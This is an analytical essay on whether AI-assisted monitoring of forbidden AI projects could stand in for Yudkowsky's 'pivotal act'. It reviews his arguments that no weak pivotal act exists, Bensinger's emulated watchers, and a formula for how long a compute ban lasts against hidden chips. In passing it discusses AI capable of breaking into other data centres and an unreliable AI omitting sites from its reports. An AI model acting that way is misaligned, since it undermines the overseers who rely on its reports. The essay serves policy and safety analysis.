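# The argument that AI-assisted monitoring cannot replace a drastic pivotal act

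## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that making one AI safe would not make the world safe, because other people would later build a dangerous one and no AI weak enough to be harmless would be strong enough to stop them. He made this argument in June 2022, in a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, and concluded that the first developers to get a powerful AI must do something drastic with it. A milder plan is for states to use AI systems they trust to find forbidden AI projects, and then to shut those projects down. He does not discuss in the list whether his argument also defeats this plan.

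The argument starts by assuming that one developer has artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do. It also assumes that the developer has aligned the system, meaning that it reliably pursues what its operators intend. The second assumption is generous, since Yudkowsky expects alignment to fail. Other developers are close behind, with systems that nobody has good reason to trust. In a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, Yudkowsky guessed that the period when only a very few groups have AGI would last three months to two years in the best case. After that, too many people would have code that destroys the world if someone turns its intelligence up far enough. He gives similar figures in the 2022 list, with five others able to destroy the world two years after the leader can.

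The followers catch up because the price of a given ability falls. Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does its tasks well. They measure the size of the run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Chips get cheaper per FLOP, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer FLOP (algorithmic progress). So a smaller company or a middling state can, some years later, afford to train a model that only the richest companies can pay for today. If states had forbidden training such models, anyone who did it anyway would be a defector, and the states and developers trying to contain the defectors would be the cautious coalition.

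### The pivotal act

An aligned AGI helps the coalition only if the coalition uses it to stop the others. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. His entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a reference site where he wrote much of his background material on alignment, defines it as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Almost nothing people do now will matter by then, except what decides whether humanity has a future. The entry also gives a more usable definition, in which a pivotal act is a good event that upsets the gameboard by either settling a win or drastically raising the chance of one.

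The definition of a pivotal act is deliberately narrow. Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded" because he expects people to stretch it. Someone who has just lost the argument that a project would save the world can still say that the project is relevant. His first example of something that doesn't qualify is an AI sealed up so tightly that it can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Such a machine would help mathematics, and mathematics helps alignment research, but it would be only one of many inputs, and the race to build AGI would go on as before. He also excludes a longer chain, in which AI causes unemployment, unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race.

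By contrast, he counts it as pivotal if an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. This would not solve alignment by itself, and the researchers might still fail, but each calendar day would give them about 27 years to work without the time pressure everyone else faced.

Yudkowsky also compares the situation to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs substantially better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal, but most cards are not aces. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A joker that permanently kept all aces in the deck would be hugely significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one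 that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although Yudkowsky would like to draw that card.

Monitoring falls between these examples. Suppose a regime slowed the dealing to a tenth of its speed for thirty years. That is far more than a 1% slowdown and far less than a permanent stop, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether such a card would be pivotal. Elsewhere in the entry, his borderline cases include a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for "dangerous" technologies, and a gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. His potential pivotal acts include preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, which he says would be only temporary in the nice case.

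So the definition does not rule out monitoring, but it sets a high bar. Even a world government is only a borderline case, and a treaty among quarrelling states would presumably fall short of that unless it kept every dangerous system from appearing. A treaty that merely improved relations between governments would not count, because friendliness between nations is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a goal so broad that almost anything can be said to contribute to it.

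### From Arbital to the 2022 list

The term spread slowly. As Raemon recounts in the LessWrong forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the Arbital entry dates from 2015, but Raemon began to hear people discuss the idea only in 2020. It caught on when MIRI published long chatroom debates between its researchers and others in the field. The debates ran from September 2021 into the autumn, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of the logs. Raemon suspects that most people picked up the term from context and never read the entry.

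"Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes as well as rescues, but by late 2021 it covered only rescues. The debates also focused on one kind of rescue, prevention. In its index to the logs, MIRI describes the pivotal acts under discussion as actions that keep any future AGI from destroying the world, and Yudkowsky uses nearly the same description in the June 2022 list. This leaves out the fast-running researchers of the Arbital entry. The preventive sense is the relevant one for monitoring, which is only an attempt at prevention.

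Yudkowsky's best-known example, burning all GPUs (the graphics processing units on which developers train most AI models), also comes from this period, and readers often misunderstand it. In the September 2021 debate, the example involved self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU. He said at once that he did not want anyone to do this, because the machines would have to handle the full complexity of the real world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He had an easier act in mind, which he did not name. He used the GPU example to indicate how much power a pivotal act takes and how far outside respectable politics it would lie.

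In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky calls burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of the power required. If it were not an overestimate, he reasons, it would be the least that could work, and therefore the right thing to do. Because he uses GPU-burning to gauge the power needed, objections to it as a policy don't answer his claim. A defender of monitoring can instead dispute the gauge. If the true requirement is only mildly below a worldwide swarm of nanomachines, then inspectors, export controls and the occasional raid could not do the job, and the defender thinks they could. Other critics object to the whole frame. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, wants the large change but objects to seeking all of it from a single act by a single agent.

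### What monitoring has to do

A monitoring regime consists of the institutions, rules and tools used to detect forbidden AI development, together with the power to stop it. In the AI-assisted version, trustworthy AI systems do much of the detecting. The work has five steps.

1. **Observe.** Inspectors and sensors collect signs of AI development: chip shipments, the electricity use of data centres, hiring, research papers, tips from insiders.
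2. **Infer.** Analysts, human or artificial, work out from the signs who is running what. A warehouse that draws a great deal of power may be training a forbidden model, or it may be streaming films.
3. **Decide.** Someone with authority judges that the evidence is good enough and chooses a response, perhaps against a nuclear-armed state or a company with powerful friends.
4. **Stop.** The coalition ends the project by persuasion, sanctions, sabotage or force, and does so before the training run finishes.
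5. **Keep doing so.** The coalition repeats all this for every project, year after year, while the smallest dangerous training run shrinks.

AI could clearly help with observing and inferring. It is less clear how much it would help with deciding and stopping, because a government can know very well what a rival is doing and still not act. As a made-up example, if each of these four steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the regime would stop about 66% of forbidden projects. An AI that made observation and inference perfect would raise that to 81%. Nearly a fifth of the projects would still get through, because governments either chose not to act or tried to stop them and failed.

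However, a regime that did stop every defector for as long as the danger lasted would do what a pivotal act in the preventive sense is supposed to do. Suppose the AI inside it were also passively safe, meaning harmless because of its limited ability, whatever its aims. (In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky's examples of perfectly safe systems are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.) The regime would then be a weak pivotal act, one that people can carry out with an AI too weak to be dangerous. In the list, Yudkowsky maintains that there are no weak pivotal acts.

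### Three claims that people run together

Three different claims tend to travel under the heading of Yudkowsky's argument:

- (a) Restraint and enforcement delay the danger without ending it.
- (b) No weak pivotal act exists.
- (c) AI-assisted monitoring is no exception to either: it only buys time, and it is not a weak pivotal act.

It matters who made which claim. Yudkowsky has complained about readers who treat his answers to particular questions as his "main" idea, and before the September 2021 debate was published, he asked people to introduce his statements with "replied that".

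Yudkowsky states the part of claim (a) that concerns restraint in the list. He writes that if all the powerful actors refrain together, they put off the deadline but do not remove it, because ever weaker actors become able to build AGI. He allows one exception, a complete halt to progress in both computer hardware and software across the whole Earth. He is less definite about enforcement. When he and Ngo returned to the subject in October 2021, he granted that governments in control of all the training chips might keep AGI locked up for about seven years, provided that nobody was tempted to turn the system up and everyone knew the point at which it became deadly. He doubts those conditions would hold. He also worried that a new approach to AI might eventually force the great powers to control individual GPUs. Extending claim (a) to cover enforcement is therefore fair to his views, but the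 wording is a reconstruction.

He states claim (b) explicitly. His reason, in brief, is that stopping everyone else takes great power, and weakness can't be what makes such a powerful system safe.

Claim (c) is not in the list. Yudkowsky comes closest to it in a short reply to Ngo in their September 2021 debate. Ngo had mentioned, as a possible pivotal act, monitoring all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky answered that, judging by how countries behave in history books, they would not accept monitoring that strict, and that the monitoring they would accept would not prevent the end of the world once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI had little to do in this plan, and asked why people should not start on it today if it could be done. Ngo did not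 think discussing the geopolitics was the best use of their time, and the two moved on.

That reply is evidence of what Yudkowsky thought of monitoring, but it is a weak basis for claim (c). Ngo's proposal was about reassuring two great powers, which is easier than catching every defector, and he gave the AI no particular task. Yudkowsky often asks the closing question about modest proposals. In November 2021, he discussed using AI to help alignment researchers with Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind. Yudkowsky said that if help with literature reviews were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on human labour to provide it.

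The question "why not now?" works well against plans in which AI plays no essential part. It works less well if AI makes inspection possible where human inspectors would be too few, too slow or too easy to fool, because that tool does not exist yet. Ngo had suggested another possible answer earlier in the same debate, when he said he expected people to take AGI much more seriously once systems near that level were in use. Governments might then accept inspections that they would refuse today.

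If no weak pivotal act exists, as (b) claims, then monitoring with a weak AI cannot be one. But anyone who proposes AI-assisted monitoring is offering a counterexample to (b), so citing (b) against them assumes what is in dispute. The case for (c) has to rest on the reasons for believing (b), and on facts about chips, states and AI systems.

Claim (a) cannot settle the matter alone either, because a delay is sometimes enough. Raemon objects to using "pivotal act" for anything that holds AGI back by a few years or decades. One commenter replied under the post that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way to turn the time into a good outcome. For example, if a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years is enough. This kind of second plan is an off-ramp, a change that ends the need for monitoring, such as a reliable method of alignment.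 The commenter insisted on an off-ramp, and others in the thread had noticed that people who talk about delay usually leave it out.

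## Why does Yudkowsky hold that no weak pivotal act exists?

Yudkowsky argues for claim (b) in items 5, 6, 7 and 11 of the 2022 list. He introduced the list as a poorly organised set of rants, and the four items overlap, so they need some rearranging to form a single argument.

In item 7, "weak" describes the AI, which has to be too limited to be dangerous. There is no limit on how violent the act itself can be. The LessWrong post *Is this a weak pivotal act* reports finding no explanation of the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts", guesses that "weak" might mean passive, or perhaps legal, and asks whether nanobots that eat evil AGIs would count. They would not, because nobody could design them without a very capable AI.

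In item 5, Yudkowsky warns against building a harmless AI and declaring victory. His example of a harmless object is a sponge, which is passively safe, but owning one doesn't stop Facebook's AI lab (his usual example of a careless competitor) from catching up six months later and destroying the world. People often ask him why developers don't just restrict AI to a task that seems safe. He thinks one of two answers nearly always applies. Either the task takes powerful thinking that is not passively safe, or, more often, doing it doesn't stop Facebook. In item 6 he concludes that while only one or a few developers have AGI, somebody has to do a single very large thing with it. He argues in item 7 that a weak AI can't do that thing, and adds a point about training in item 11.

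Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Once one developer has AGI, others will have it within months or a few years, and one of them will destroy the world unless something stops them all.
2. A safe AI that does not stop the others leaves this danger in place.
3. So before the others catch up, someone has to carry out an act that stops them all.
4. Either people could carry out that act unaided, or they could not.
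5. If they could, they could do it now, and they have no reason to wait for AI.
6. If they could not, an AI has to work out something that people cannot work out for themselves.
7. An AI that can work out how to stop every other developer is too capable to be passively safe.
8. Developers also cannot train the necessary ability somewhere safe, where mistakes are cheap, and then count on it in the real world.
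9. So, apart from anything people could already do today, no act is both strong enough to stop the other developers and possible with an AI that is safe because it is weak.

Step 1 depends on how fast the cost of a dangerous training run falls. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates step 2 by arguing that shutting down 5% of AI research today would make everyone die slightly later, rather than prevent 5% of the deaths. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejects step 3 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), because he thinks many smaller measures can greatly reduce the risk without any of them being pivotal.

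The dilemma is in steps 4 to 7. Its weakest point is the inference from "people can't do this" to "people can't work out how to do this". Yudkowsky makes that inference within one sentence of item 7, and whether it holds depends on why people can't do it.

### Things people could do now

Readers pressed Yudkowsky on step 5 soon after he published the first debate with Ngo in November 2021. One proposed launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth, and pointed out that a person of average intelligence could have thought of it. Yudkowsky replied that this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved so much that the old server farms could run an AGI. The reader answered that a ten-year delay still seemed pivotal, because if AI were about to kill everyone within six months to two years,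 the delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

Someone else in the thread went further, arguing that if a workable act needed only human intelligence, somebody would have thought of it and people would already be doing it. The first reader called this an incredibly bad argument, since it would also prove that nobody can ever invent anything. The reply was that invention has no deadline and builds on earlier inventions, whereas a pivotal act has to succeed with present knowledge, before AGI arrives.

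That is a fair answer about invention, but the inference still doesn't follow, because people leave undone many things they know how to do. Yudkowsky's own politics since 2022 are an example. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a treaty that would confine all the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs to a limited number of data centres, where operators could use them only under international supervision. Such a treaty requires no new idea and no AI. MIRI had already changed its strategy in 2023. It judged that shifts in public opinion had made serious regulation more likely, and began working for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand the subject far better.

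None of this contradicts the list outright, because a working treaty would be something people can do unaided, which step 5 allows for. But in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people can't solve the problem now because other actors oppose them. If that opposition can soften as governments become more frightened, then "can't" partly meant "won't agree to", and step 6 no longer follows. Governments that won't agree might need an easier way to check on each other, or a stronger reason to be afraid, rather than an AI to think of a solution for them.

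### Ideas and labour

Some tasks are out of human reach because people lack the necessary ideas. No number of medieval blacksmiths could have built a jet engine. Other tasks consist of easy pieces but take more work than anyone can get done. Step 6 covers only the first kind, and much of monitoring seems to be the second.

Suppose a monitoring regime requires someone to look at every permit, power record and satellite image in the world each day. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. At one image per square kilometre and one minute per image, the images alone would take 310,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If the world also produces 50 million new permits and power records a day (an invented figure), and each takes five minutes to read, they would add about 520,000 shifts. Allowing for weekends, the regime would need nearly 1.2 million analysts, who would cost $58 billion a year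 at $50,000 each. An AI that could process each item for a fifth of a cent, also an invented figure, would cost about $145 million a year.

An AI of roughly human ability would be enough for this reading, since an ordinary trained analyst could handle each item. The AI would cost a four-hundredth as much as the analyst, which would make an otherwise absurdly expensive programme affordable.

The example also avoids the problem in step 8. In item 11, Yudkowsky says you don't get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. But developers can fail as often as they like at teaching an AI to tell whether a photograph shows a data centre or a furniture warehouse. They can test it on buildings whose contents they already know, and nobody gets hurt when it is wrong. Christiano makes a more general version of this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects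 early powerful systems to do impressive projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and then combining those abilities in large collaborations, with many humans involved at first. He thinks item 11 ignores such systems. Monitoring fits his description better than nanotechnology does, because it already divides into small tasks.

The first problem with the example is that 1.2 million analysts is not an impossible number. The great powers spend many times $58 billion a year on their armed forces, so they could afford to hire the analysts if reading everything were enough to save the world. Yudkowsky's question "why not now?" therefore still has some force. A defender of monitoring can answer that no state would open its records to a million foreign clerks, some of them spies, but might open them to a machine that never leaves the building and reports only what the treaty allows. That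 is plausible, but then the AI's contribution is mostly confidentiality, and the argument depends less on the claim that there is too little human labour.

The second problem is that an AI could read every document and still miss a hidden project. A competent defector might leave only scattered evidence, such as a building permit in one country, an order for electrical transformers in another and a shipment of chips to a third, all under unrelated names. About 200 million items a day make some 20 quadrillion pairs, and neither people nor machines will compare them all, so someone has to guess which items belong together. Good detectives and auditors do this, so it isn't superhuman work, but it is harder to train an AI to do than recognising a warehouse, because nobody has a large collection of known hidden AI projects to train it on. Monitoring therefore still requires ideas, though perhaps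 only of the kind that people already have.

Step 7 is also too broad, because an AI can think of some kinds of things that people can't and still be harmless. In September 2021, in a comment in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before the world ends. He was not so fine with an AI designing nanomachinery. He called these different orders of problem and thought it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery had a path to pivotal impact. Step 7 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that an AI is dangerous if it can outthink people about how to act in the physical world against opponents. That description fits nanotechnology much more obviously than it fits the detective work in monitoring.

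An engineer who argued against pivotal acts in general in 2022 had another doubt about step 6. He thought that coming up with a solution was probably less than 1% of the effort in the systems he had worked on. The rest was building it, finding out that it didn't work, and trying again. If that is typical, a lack of cleverness is often not what holds people back. This also counts against Yudkowsky's preferred kind of act, because a brilliant AI would still have to wait for factories and parts. It counts somewhat less against monitoring, because the AI could start by reading existing records and data from existing satellites, though a regime would still have to build any new inspection equipment the treaty required.

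### Opponents who are as strong as you are

Yudkowsky can reply that the obstacle is opposition, not a shortage of labour. He argues in item 7 that people can't solve the problem because other actors on roughly the same level don't want them to. A million extra readers would not change this. The owner of a forbidden data centre can buy the same AI and have it forge permits and split the power contract among forty shell companies. A government that has refused to admit inspectors can keep refusing after an AI has found the data centre.

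A commenter on the list drew a stronger conclusion from the premise that AI companies defend themselves about equally well. A pivotal act would have to disrupt other companies' plans, and an AI that can get through their defences can also get through yours, which at the very least gives it full control of your data centre. This is a good argument for step 7 when the AI does the disrupting. It is weak when the AI only reads power bills and people do everything else, because inspectors, courts and soldiers can shut down a data centre without giving the AI the ability to break into anything.

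The remaining objection is simpler: opponents can hide or refuse to comply. Its strength depends on who the opponents are. In Yudkowsky's list, a single developer faces other developers, and the states behind them, as equals, whereas the monitoring plan is supposed to have the most powerful states on the same side. If the United States or China defects, Yudkowsky's premise holds, and AI-assisted monitoring makes little difference because everyone already knows roughly where the largest data centres are. But the coalition is much stronger than a small company defecting in a country that keeps the treaty. Both can buy AI labour, but the coalition can afford far more of it and can also use the police.

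AI labour becomes more useful for monitoring over time if, as Yudkowsky expects, ever weaker actors become able to build AGI. Early on, there are a few strong opponents, who are easy to find but hard to stop. Later there are many weak ones, who are hard to find but easier to stop, at least on the territory of cooperative states. The claim that "labour was never the obstacle" therefore fits the early period but not the later one. This only partly helps the case for monitoring, because the regime must first get through the early period, which depends on an agreement between governments that no amount of AI labour can produce.

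### Bensinger's emulated watchers

In 2022, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied to Critch with an example of a pivotal act meant to be less destructive than melting every GPU and easier to align. Developers would use AGI to build whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, accurate enough to think as those people do. They would then run thousands of very fast copies of their best thinkers. Bensinger thought this might make it realistic to monitor the world's AGI progress and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a large scale.

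Someone at MIRI did propose monitoring as a pivotal act. Bensinger did not give a speed for the emulations, but at 10,000 times normal speed, the figure in Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, a copy that never slept could work 30,000 eight-hour shifts a day, and 28 copies could do all the reading in the example above. The other copies could do the detective work, with years of thinking time between one morning's records and the next. Because the copies are people, or very close to it, the developers would also understand what the copies want better than they would understand what an alien machine wants.

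The act is not weak, though, because somebody has to make the emulations. In the Arbital entry, the AI that does this can build and deploy molecular nanotechnology, and it has to invent a device that scans living brains. Yudkowsky stipulates that the AI may not model human minds in great detail and must develop the device without simulating whole human brains as test cases. He sets these limits because he considers such modelling especially dangerous. In his September 2021 debate with Ngo, he described engineering nanosystems as lethally dangerous work for an AI, but less dangerous than modelling human psychology in tremendous detail. An AI that can design brain scanners has abilities close to those needed for both.

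Someone who discussed the idea with Bensinger found it much more reasonable than burning all GPUs, but worried that dangerous AI would arrive first, because emulation would probably take experiments on human brains whose results an early advanced AI wouldn't have. They also worried that Bensinger had not explained how the watchers would uncover every project or what they would do to stop one. Bensinger holds that a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster. He accepts that safety is an ongoing process, but wants a fast, discrete action to start that process and halt the spread of AGI indefinitely.

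In Bensinger's example, the strong, dangerous AI is needed only to create the emulations that do the monitoring, and the developers could in principle switch it off afterwards. If a weaker technology could supply good enough watchers, the plan would not need the strong AI. Ordinary language models are an obvious candidate, since developers can already copy them cheaply and they read far faster than people do. But Bensinger asked for copies of the best thinkers, presumably because thousands of years of first-rate thought each day would give the coalition new ideas about where projects might hide and how to stop them quietly, as well as clerical labour. His example is therefore evidence that a good enough monitoring regime could be pivotal, but not that large numbers of average analysts would be good enough.

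### What would count as a counterexample?

One can make "there are no weak pivotal acts" true by definition, but the claim then doesn't help us judge AI-assisted monitoring. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggests thinking of an advanced agent as one with enough cognitive capacity to cause an event that matters on an astronomical scale, good or bad. If a dangerous AI is simply an advanced agent in this sense, then every AI that can carry out a pivotal act counts as dangerous, including one used for monitoring, whether or not it would do any harm.

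Yudkowsky has described what would change his mind about weak pivotal acts. In the Arbital entry, he writes that if a reader thought of a spectacularly clever use for the sealed theorem-prover that put humanity on a direct path to winning, MIRI would treat it as a high-priority line of research. In the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that a way to save the world by proving theorems would immediately take priority over everything else. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. In that case, developers might build a shallow mind that found the proof by memorising an enormous number of patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

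A counterexample could refute the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, so it matters how hard people have looked for one. Yudkowsky writes in item 11 that weak pivotal acts are unknown, and "not for want of people looking for them". The public record of that search is thin. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page has thirteen posts from November 2021 to August 2025, including a proposal for pivotal acts from mathematical AIs, a question about bacteria that decompose metal, and a query from someone in Russia about a pre-order. People may have searched harder in private, and Yudkowsky did not disclose his own favourite act, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the search has been. A small community searched for a few years, mostly in private and mostly for things that one AI developer could do alone, which is weak evidence about what states could do together.

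His confidence also rose faster than the published evidence did. In September 2021 he said that no act within human power existed "so far as I can tell". Nine months later he wrote of weak pivotal acts that "nothing like that exists". Apart from the failed searches, his only support is the dilemma, which is a good argument against a company that hopes to overpower its equals with a clever but harmless machine, but a much weaker one against a coalition of states that wants a great deal of material read. So claim (b) is best taken as a generalisation from failed searches, with an argument that explains some of the failures.

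Monitoring would be a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim only if it met three conditions. The AI would have to be too limited to do great harm even if its aims were bad. The regime using it would have to stop every dangerous project. And the regime would have to fail without the AI, since otherwise people could do the job now. A regime that meets any two of these conditions is easy to describe. An AI that sorts satellite images meets the first, but it does not stop anyone by itself. Bensinger's emulations might meet the second and third.

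In item 30 of the list, Yudkowsky also rules out having the AI only propose plans for people to check. He argues that if people could not have come up with a plan, they can't foresee everything it will do. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because in almost every field of research and development it is far easier to check an answer than to find one. Monitoring is an unusually good example for Christiano's view. It may take a very good analyst to suspect that a certain warehouse holds 20,000 chips, but anyone with a warrant can check by visiting it. However, inspectors who visit every site on the AI's list still won't know which sites an unreliable AI left off.

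However, a monitoring regime could work even if claim (b) is entirely true, so its defenders don't have to find a counterexample. This would be the case if frightened governments could run an adequate regime with human analysts, and AI only made it cheaper and less intrusive, because people could then run it unaided.

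## How quickly does the computing power needed for a dangerous system fall?

A monitoring regime has to find every training run large enough to produce a dangerous system, which gets harder as the computing power needed for such a run falls. In item 4 of the list, Yudkowsky expects it to fall because "GPUs are everywhere, and knowledge of algorithms is constantly being improved and published". He therefore argues that joint restraint by the powerful actors "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it", unless hardware and software progress both come to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

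He doesn't say how fast the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, which affects how long a world treaty could delay one. A two-year delay would hardly justify a treaty, but a thirty-year delay might be long enough to solve alignment.

### A formula for the delay

Let R be the number of FLOP that a dangerous system needs on the day a ban begins. Let H be the hidden capacity, the largest training run that a defector can complete without being detected. Each year, better methods divide the requirement by some factor k, so after t years it is R/k^t. The defector can meet it once it has fallen to H, which happens after

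T = ln(R/H) / ln(k) years.

For example, R might be 10^27 FLOP and H 10^24. Nobody knows the true value of R, but 10^27 FLOP is about twice what Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tentatively estimates for the training of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 10^15 operations a second at its best and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that speed, 80 chips would need a year to do 10^24 FLOP, and 320 chips would need three months. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the price of an H100 at around $30,000, so 320 would cost just under $10 million. A state or a moderately rich company could surely hide that many. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, 80,000 of these chips would need a year, and that many would be much harder to hide.

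The ban therefore starts with a thousandfold margin. If k = 3, the margin lasts about 6 years. If k = 1.3, it lasts about 26 years, and if k = 1, it lasts forever. Finding 90% of the hidden chips would make the margin ten times larger, which adds only 2 years at k = 3, compared with nearly 9 at k = 1.3.

The formula so far assumes that hidden capacity stays fixed. If it grows by a factor g each year, the denominator becomes ln(k) + ln(g). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, so a defector with a constant secret budget and access to ordinary suppliers would have g = 1.5. Hidden capacity could also grow faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and a defector who could divert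 a constant share of those sales would grow at the same rate. A regime that controlled chip factories and kept finding hidden chips might instead make hidden capacity shrink.

The table shows how many years the thousandfold margin lasts in each case.

| k | Hidden capacity constant | Hidden capacity grows 1.5× a year | Hidden capacity shrinks 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never runs out | 17 | never runs out |
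| 1.3 | 26 | 10 | 48 |
| 2.1 | 9.3 | 6.0 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The top row shows why Yudkowsky's exception covers hardware as well as software. Even if algorithms never improve again, a defector whose chips get 1.5 times better each year catches up in 17 years.

However, his exception is stricter than it needs to be. The margin doesn't shrink as long as k multiplied by g is no more than 1, so a regime can make up for some software progress by removing hidden chips. At k = 1.3, it would have to cut hidden capacity by 23% a year. At k = 3, the cut would have to be two-thirds a year, which sounds hopeless. Removing hidden chips helps most when research is already slow, and barely matters at k = 10 or 20.

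Hidden capacity can shrink only so far, because people own gaming computers. A single top-end gaming card can do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. At k = 1.3, the requirement falls to that level after about 48 years, so the table lists 48 instead of the 176 that the formula gives. At k = 3, it takes less than 12 years. Peter Barnett of MIRI writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

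### How low can the requirement go?

Under the formula, the requirement falls forever, which can't be right, since any dangerous system must take some computation to train. If the least that could ever suffice is 10^25 FLOP, a defector who can hide only 10^24 FLOP never succeeds, whatever k is. Item 4 therefore also depends on a premise that Yudkowsky doesn't state there, namely that the minimum possible requirement is below what defectors can hide.

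The usual evidence for this premise is the human brain, which by common estimates does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person becomes a competent scientist on roughly 10^24 FLOP. That equals the hidden capacity in the example, but the match doesn't mean much, because estimates of the brain's speed vary by a factor of about a hundred in each direction.

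If chips can do what brains do, the brain puts an upper limit of roughly 10^24 on the minimum computing power a dangerous system needs. The minimum could be lower, because evolution had no reason to find the way to make a mind that uses the least computing power. So a defender of monitoring can't use the brain to argue that the requirement will stop falling at 10^24, and Yudkowsky's side can't use it to argue that the requirement will fall to 10^22, the level to which a strict regime might reduce hidden capacity.

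Even the upper limit is uncertain, because the lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby is born with. Someone would have to find a substitute for that evolution, by insight or by an enormous search. But once one person finds and publishes it, every defector can use it. A child can learn from far less data than a language model needs, but nobody has worked out how to reproduce this, so we can't use the brain to predict when the computing requirement will fall.

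One human-level mind isn't very dangerous. The danger comes from running a great many, or running them very fast, and that takes chips, just as training does. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP a second to run, the defector's 320 chips could run at most a few hundred at human speed. A few hundred tireless scientists could do a lot of damage, especially if they broke into other people's data centres, but it isn't obvious that they could destroy the world. So the computing power needed for a dangerous system may depend on what it takes to run the system as well as to train it.

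### Measurements of k

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and his colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes k about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

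Other methods have given similar estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models and adjusting for the falling price of hardware, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a factor of about 3.5 by comparing models of different sizes within two families.

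More recent data, which include some of the later stages of training, point to faster progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he picked out the models that had reached that score with less computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60-fold. His overall guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

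Scher's individual lines showed the computing power needed falling by anywhere from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and a commenter said this range showed that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Scher removed both models and got an average of 44 and a median that was still 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks. But the disagreement was smaller than it looked, because the commenter's own forecast for the next year implied a fall of nearly 13 times.

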